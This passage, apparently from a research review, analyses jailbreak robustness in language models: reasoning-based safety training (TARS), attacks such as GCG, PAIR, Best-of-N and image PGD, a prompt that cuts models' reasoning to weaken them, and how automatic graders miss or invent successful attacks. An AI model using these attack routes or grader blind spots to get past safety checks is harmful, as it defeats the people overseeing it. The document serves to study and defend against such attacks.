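3. Let the model reason and answer, then reward safety on the harmful prompts and helpfulness on the others.

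On harmful prompts, an automatic moderation system gives the answer a harm score $m$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m<0.1,\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model gets no reward at all if its reasoning lacks the markers that show where it begins and ends.

The tests of TARS used four attacks, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and persuasion. At the same rate of over-refusal, the model trained with TARS resisted these attacks better than one trained with the same reinforcement learning but no reasoning, and better than one fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. It also did better than models about five times its size that were defended with Circuit Breakers. The training data included adversarial prompts, but none generated by these four methods, so the result is evidence against a strict reading of the coverage prediction.

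The model failed more often when an attack disrupted its reasoning. PAIR almost never did this, but under GCG only 69% of responses contained the marker that ends the reasoning. In the other responses, the model might begin a harmful answer where the reasoning belonged, or never finish reasoning. It resisted 93% of GCG attacks when the marker was present and 84% when it was missing.

These figures may be too favourable. Kim and colleagues aimed GCG at the first words of the reasoning because targeting the final answer would have taken too much computation. They acknowledge that more computation or a better target could make the attack stronger. Testing a reasoning model with an attack designed for models that answer at once could produce the kind of false assurance seen in research on image attacks.

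Reasoning also changes the prediction about compute, because a developer who relies on it may not need to train on each new family of jailbreaks but must run extra computation every time someone uses the model. Attackers can try to reduce that computation. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made models reason less and left them more exposed, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. A provider can at least watch for answers with unusually little reasoning.

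### Judging whether an attack succeeded

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the predicted label differs from the correct one. Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded requires reading the answer and judging whether it is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model for this, and the choice of model can drastically change the result.

Bin Safi gave eight graders the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and the same instructions for sorting them into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The table shows five of the graders.

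| Grader | Answers labelled as compliance | Answers not labelled as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

When Llama-3.1-8B graded a second model's answers, it labeled none of them as compliance, yet its labels matched those of the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the answers. Most answers were clear refusals, so a grader could match the reference often and still miss every successful attack.

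The errors also depended on the jailbreak family. The reference grader found 26 compliant answers among the first model's responses to requests framed as fiction. gpt-oss-20b also labelled all 26 as compliance, while Llama-3.1-8B and another small grader labelled none as compliance. The instructions gave retreating into fiction as one form of evasion, and these two graders seem to have reacted to the fictional style instead of the content. A developer using either one could conclude that fictional framing never works.

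This comparison had no definitive correct labels. But human annotators found compliance in about 27% of answers, after their sample was weighted to match the full set, while the reference grader found it in about 17% of the same sample. The reference grader was therefore probably missing some successful attacks too.

Other graders make the opposite mistake. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared graders with human labels on 596 answers. For every 100 harmful answers, a classifier built for this task caught 97 but flagged about 19 harmless ones. Three general language models caught between 6 and 65 of every 100 harmful answers.

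False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that tries 1,000 versions of a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack of this kind, had the highest success rate according to the automatic grader and the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

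For that audit, people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic grader had already flagged as harmful. They judged 1,437 (22%) of them harmful, although the paper gives this share as 78%. The count fits better with the rest of the paper, which also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other graders did little better than chance. This is partly because the first grader had already removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to grade. The audit also cannot show how many harmful answers graders miss.

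A harmful-looking answer may still be of little use to the attacker. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking the models. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A success rate based only on whether the model complied can therefore overstate the help an attacker gets. The drop varied between attacks, so two families of attacks with equal success rates may not be equally dangerous.

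Grading errors affect some predictions more than others. A test of the trade-off compares the same jailbreak family on a joint model and a specialist, so the grader's bias on that family partly cancels out, unless training changes the style of the answers. A test of coverage compares different families, so a 20-point difference could come entirely from grading errors. A defence can also look strong because the grader overlooks its failures. Testers can guard against this by having people label a sample of answers from every combination of family and model, including answers the grader called safe.

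### Checks around the model

The image experiments usually tested a classifier alone, against an attacker with unlimited attempts. A company that runs a chat model on its own servers can check answers before users see them and suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to suspended accounts.

We can estimate how much suspending accounts might help from the red-teaming test of Zaremba and colleagues. Attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, or about a 9% chance on each attempt, and 22.6 at the highest, or about 4%. If the company suspended an account after five failed attempts, an attacker would succeed before being suspended about 38% of the time at the lowest level and 20% at the highest. This assumes that attempts are independent, that the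 company notices every failure and that the attacker has only one account.

The last assumption is the weakest, because an attacker can open new accounts or develop the attack on another model first. In the same study, 19% of the successful prompts from lower levels also worked at the highest level, so someone with a handful of prepared prompts has a fair chance of succeeding before the fifth failure. Suspending accounts also doesn't protect an open model that attackers run on their own computers.

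Rando and colleagues accept that layers of protection help users, but warn that the layers make security harder to study. Outsiders cannot tell which layer stopped an attack, and the company may change any layer without notice. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence about the whole service on the day of the test, and does not show that the coverage prediction is wrong for the model inside it.

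### Failures that resemble the image record

Each of these differences may help language models or makes their failures harder to measure, but none has stopped failures like those of image classifiers. Inpainting succeeded on 77% of requests against a model that had trained on several kinds of jailbreak, and people broke defences that automated attacks had barely affected. The attacks sought the same kinds of harmful answers as the training examples, so sharing a target was not enough to protect these models.

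Reasoning does not reliably prevent such failures either, at least when the attack comes through an image. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a different model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that the attack success rate was 46% and was still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. They suggest that extra computation when a model is used helps more if its training has covered the components of the attack.

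They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The first had no adversarial training, the second had an image encoder fine-tuned on attacked images, and the third had adversarial training from the start on far more data. They used PGD to alter an image to try to make each model produce a chosen insult. In half of the tests, the prompt included an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the model is further from producing the insult.

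| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the model with the most adversarial training. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the three models differ in more than the amount of adversarial training. But McDonald and colleagues also found that a reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until they fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked images.

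These attacks were on images, and nobody has run the same comparison across jailbreak families in text. If text attacks behave similarly, reasoning could help a model resist new combinations of methods it has partly seen in training, but would help much less against a family unlike any of them. A direct test would train models on one, three and six families, give each the same range of reasoning budgets, and measure how much the extra reasoning lowers the success rate of attacks from a family that none of the models had seen.
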